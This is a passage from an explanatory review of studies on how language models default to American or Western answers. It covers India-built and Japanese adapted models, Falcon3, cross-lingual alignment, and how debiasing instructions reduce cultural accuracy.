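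*Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) tested language models with and without web search. Search improved the models' scores on multiple-choice questions about cultural facts. But when the models wrote open-ended answers, human raters did not find the answers written with search any more familiar with the culture than those written without it. Search also made stereotyped judgments more likely.

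Retrieval can also repeat the default it is meant to correct. A search for "when does the tax year end" doesn't specify a country, so it may well return American pages. This could be one reason web search doubled Claude's rate of US-centered answers in the WildSEEK study. The system has to identify the user's country before it can choose a local source.

### Models built for India

Several governments and companies have built models for their own languages or regions, often promising a better fit with local culture. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested that promise by comparing six models built for India with six global ones.

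They first used 94 opinion-survey questions on which Indians and Americans give different answers. One asks whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. In India, 53% of people said it would be somewhat or very good, compared with 17% in the United States. Sarvam-M, the strongest of the Indian models, chose "very bad" 98% of the time. The researchers measured which country a model was closer to with this formula:

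lean = (similarity to Indians − similarity to Americans) ÷ (1 − similarity between Indians and Americans)

A score of 1 means that the model fully matches Indian opinion, and −1 means that it fully matches American opinion. For example, if the two countries' answers have a similarity of 0.6, and a model's answers have a similarity of 0.5 to India's and 0.7 to America's, the model's score is (0.5 − 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = −0.5.

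Sarvam-M scored −0.22, closer to Americans than to Indians, and none of the models leaned clearly toward India when asked in English. But Sarvam-M's answers on military rule didn't match either country's. It called military rule "very bad" almost every time, while only 63% of Americans did.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that the average American is closer to Indian values than any of the Indian models is. This claim rests on the same ten-question map of values, whose results shift with small changes in wording. With some prompts, Sarvam-M was closer to Indian values than the average American is.

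Four of the Indian models are adaptations of global ones, so the researchers could check whether the adaptation added knowledge. They asked each pair 46 multiple-choice questions about Indian culture:

| Global model | Indian adaptation | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Gajendra | 57% | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B | Airavata | 57% | 52% |
| Gemma 7B | Aryabhatta | 50% | 53% |
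| Mistral 3.1 24B | Sarvam-M | 81% | 79% |

With 46 questions, a change of two or three points is about one question, so the last two rows show little change. Gajendra's drop is large enough to take seriously. Sarvam-M also did much worse than the original model on 29 questions about Indian manners, scoring 35% compared with 61%. These questions were in English, which may put models adapted for Indian languages at a disadvantage, but most of the models followed instructions too poorly in Hindi for the researchers to rely on Hindi tests.

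The researchers also repeated the earlier writing experiment with 115 Indians, who got suggestions from either Sarvam-M or GPT-4o. Sarvam-M's first suggestion for a festival was usually Diwali, while GPT-4o's was Christmas. But 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian. When one person wrote about India's Independence Day, the model suggested a barbecue, as Americans might have on July 4.

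Telling the model that the user was Indian made all the first suggestions Indian, but the wording remained generic, with phrases like "spices that tell a story". Texts written with Sarvam-M (average similarity 0.575) were only slightly more like unaided Indian writing than those written with GPT-4o (0.559).

### Why an adapted model keeps its defaults

An adapted model starts with what the original learned from its training text, which is usually far larger than the new data. Much of the new data also comes from English. Agarwal and colleagues found that the developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra had machine-translated English instructions into Hindi or other Indian languages. Like translated web pages, these instructions can keep their American subject matter.

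Training a model from scratch may not solve the problem either. Krutrim-2 seems to be an Indian company's own model rather than an adaptation of an existing one, yet its opinions also leaned toward the United States. Arabic-only models showed a similar problem in CAMeL because so much of their training text was about Western subjects.

The Japanese Swallow models suggest that more local text can help. Their developers continued pretraining global models on a large amount of Japanese text, then fine-tuned them in Japanese. On the questions about Japan in *CARE*, Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.63 and its Swallow version scored 5.69. Further training on native speakers' ratings raised the Swallow version's score to 6.01, higher than the 5.82 of a standard Llama with about nine times as many parameters.

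A second Japanese test found much less benefit. *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) compared four Swallow models with the Llama models they came from, and three did slightly worse. The test questions often require a chain of reasoning, such as working out someone's sex from a festival they attended as a child. Training on extra Japanese text may help a model say more about Japan without making it better at that kind of inference.

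### A model from Abu Dhabi

*Computational Orientalism* (Shahid, 2026) examined how a regional model describes its own region. It compared GPT-4 with Falcon3-7B, from a government-backed institute in Abu Dhabi, in 280 conversations. Each conversation got a score from 0 to 3 on seven patterns, such as treating Western political theories as neutral. Most of the scoring drew on Edward Said's account of Orientalism, the Western habit of treating the Middle East as a single, passive and backward place that outsiders must explain.

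Falcon, the regional model, showed these patterns more strongly than GPT-4, averaging 2.18 against 1.73. The difference may come from size, since Falcon has only 7 billion parameters. The scores are also uncertain because another model, Claude, assigned them, and Shahid did not formally measure Claude's agreement with human raters. In one conversation about political debate, GPT-4 scored higher, at 2.57 against Falcon's 0.43.

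Falcon 3 was also the model that almost never defaulted to US answers on LocQA's practical questions. A model can therefore avoid American answers and still describe its own region in Western terms, although Falcon's low LocQA score could also mean that it gave few definite answers.

Shahid argues that a developer's location matters only if its training data is largely separate from Western sources, and cites research in which the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot reflected Chinese norms. Most of the evidence from India and Japan fits this argument, since local training text seems to matter more there than a local developer.

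### Sharing knowledge across languages

Developers want a model to use facts learned from English text when it answers in Korean. This is useful for facts that are the same everywhere, such as the share of the human body that is water. But emergency numbers vary by country, and a model that carries the American one over into Korean may give people in Seoul 911 as the number to call.

*Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) measured this trade-off in Gemma 3 12B in six languages, using academic questions to test shared knowledge and BLEnD to test local knowledge. The study removed the country from BLEnD's questions, so the model had to infer it from the language. This makes it one of the few studies that test how a training method affects a default.

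Researchers tried several ways of sharing knowledge between languages. One made the model's internal states more alike for sentences with the same meaning in two languages, which raised academic scores by 2.3 percentage points. Another trained the model to prefer replies in the language of the question, which raised academic scores by 1.9 points but lowered local scores by 3.4. Ordinary fine-tuning on translated examples raised academic scores by 0.9 points and did the least harm to local answers. All the training methods made the model more likely to pick an American or British answer to a question in another language.

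Steering recovered some of the loss, raising the local score of the model fine-tuned on translated examples from 46.9% to 48.1%. This suggests that the training had hidden some local knowledge without erasing it. Steering worked best in deeper layers, where it didn't interfere with shared knowledge. Models trained with the stronger methods responded less to steering.

These changes are small, and the test matches each language to only one country. For questions in Spanish, only the answer for Spain counted as correct, so a model that gave the correct answer for Mexico would lose points.

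### Social bias and cultural common sense

Developers also train models not to judge people by their sex, age or job, which can make the models ignore legitimate cultural clues. Yamamoto and colleagues built SOBACO, a Japanese test with 11,952 questions in matching pairs, to measure this. In one pair, Sato and Suzuki are a man and a woman in a relationship, and the model has to identify the woman.

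In the first version, Suzuki has hit Sato. The right answer is "unknown", and a model that says Sato is relying on a stereotype. In the second, Sato celebrated Shichi-go-san, a children's festival, at the ages of three and seven. Girls traditionally celebrate it at those ages and boys at five, so Sato is the woman. The researchers measured stereotypes with this formula:

bias score = (stereotyped answers − answers that reverse the stereotype) ÷ all valid answers

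Researchers gave ten models four kinds of instructions meant to reduce bias, including identifying the stereotyped answer before choosing and reconsidering the first answer. When these instructions reduced bias, they usually also reduced accuracy on the cultural questions, by up to 75% of the original score. Scores on general common-sense questions, such as naming the US capital, mostly changed little. Across all the models, larger reductions in bias tended to come with larger losses in cultural accuracy (a correlation of 0.61).

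In the worst result, a model lost three-quarters of its score on the cultural questions. Even the best model started at only 67%, so a loss that large would leave any model below 17%, well under the 33% expected from guessing. The model was probably answering "unknown" to nearly everything, which removes bias on this test but also ignores the festival. Fine-tuning a Swallow model on questions from an American bias test similarly lowered both its bias and its accuracy on Japanese culture.

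The test has only 66 topics of each kind, and the researchers didn't try an instruction that warned against stereotypes while asking the model to use cultural knowledge. Such an instruction might avoid much of the loss.

### What OpenAI measures

Large developers have started to publish their own cultural tests. OpenAI's IndQA (2025) has 2,278 questions in 12 languages on subjects such as Indian food, history, literature and law. Experts from across India wrote the questions, instead of translating them from English, and set the criteria that a model uses to grade each reply. The open-ended format is closer to ordinary use than multiple choice.

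IndQA mainly tests knowledge and reasoning, because its questions are about India. A model could explain a Tamil poem perfectly and still give the American deadline to someone in Chennai who asks in English when their taxes are due.
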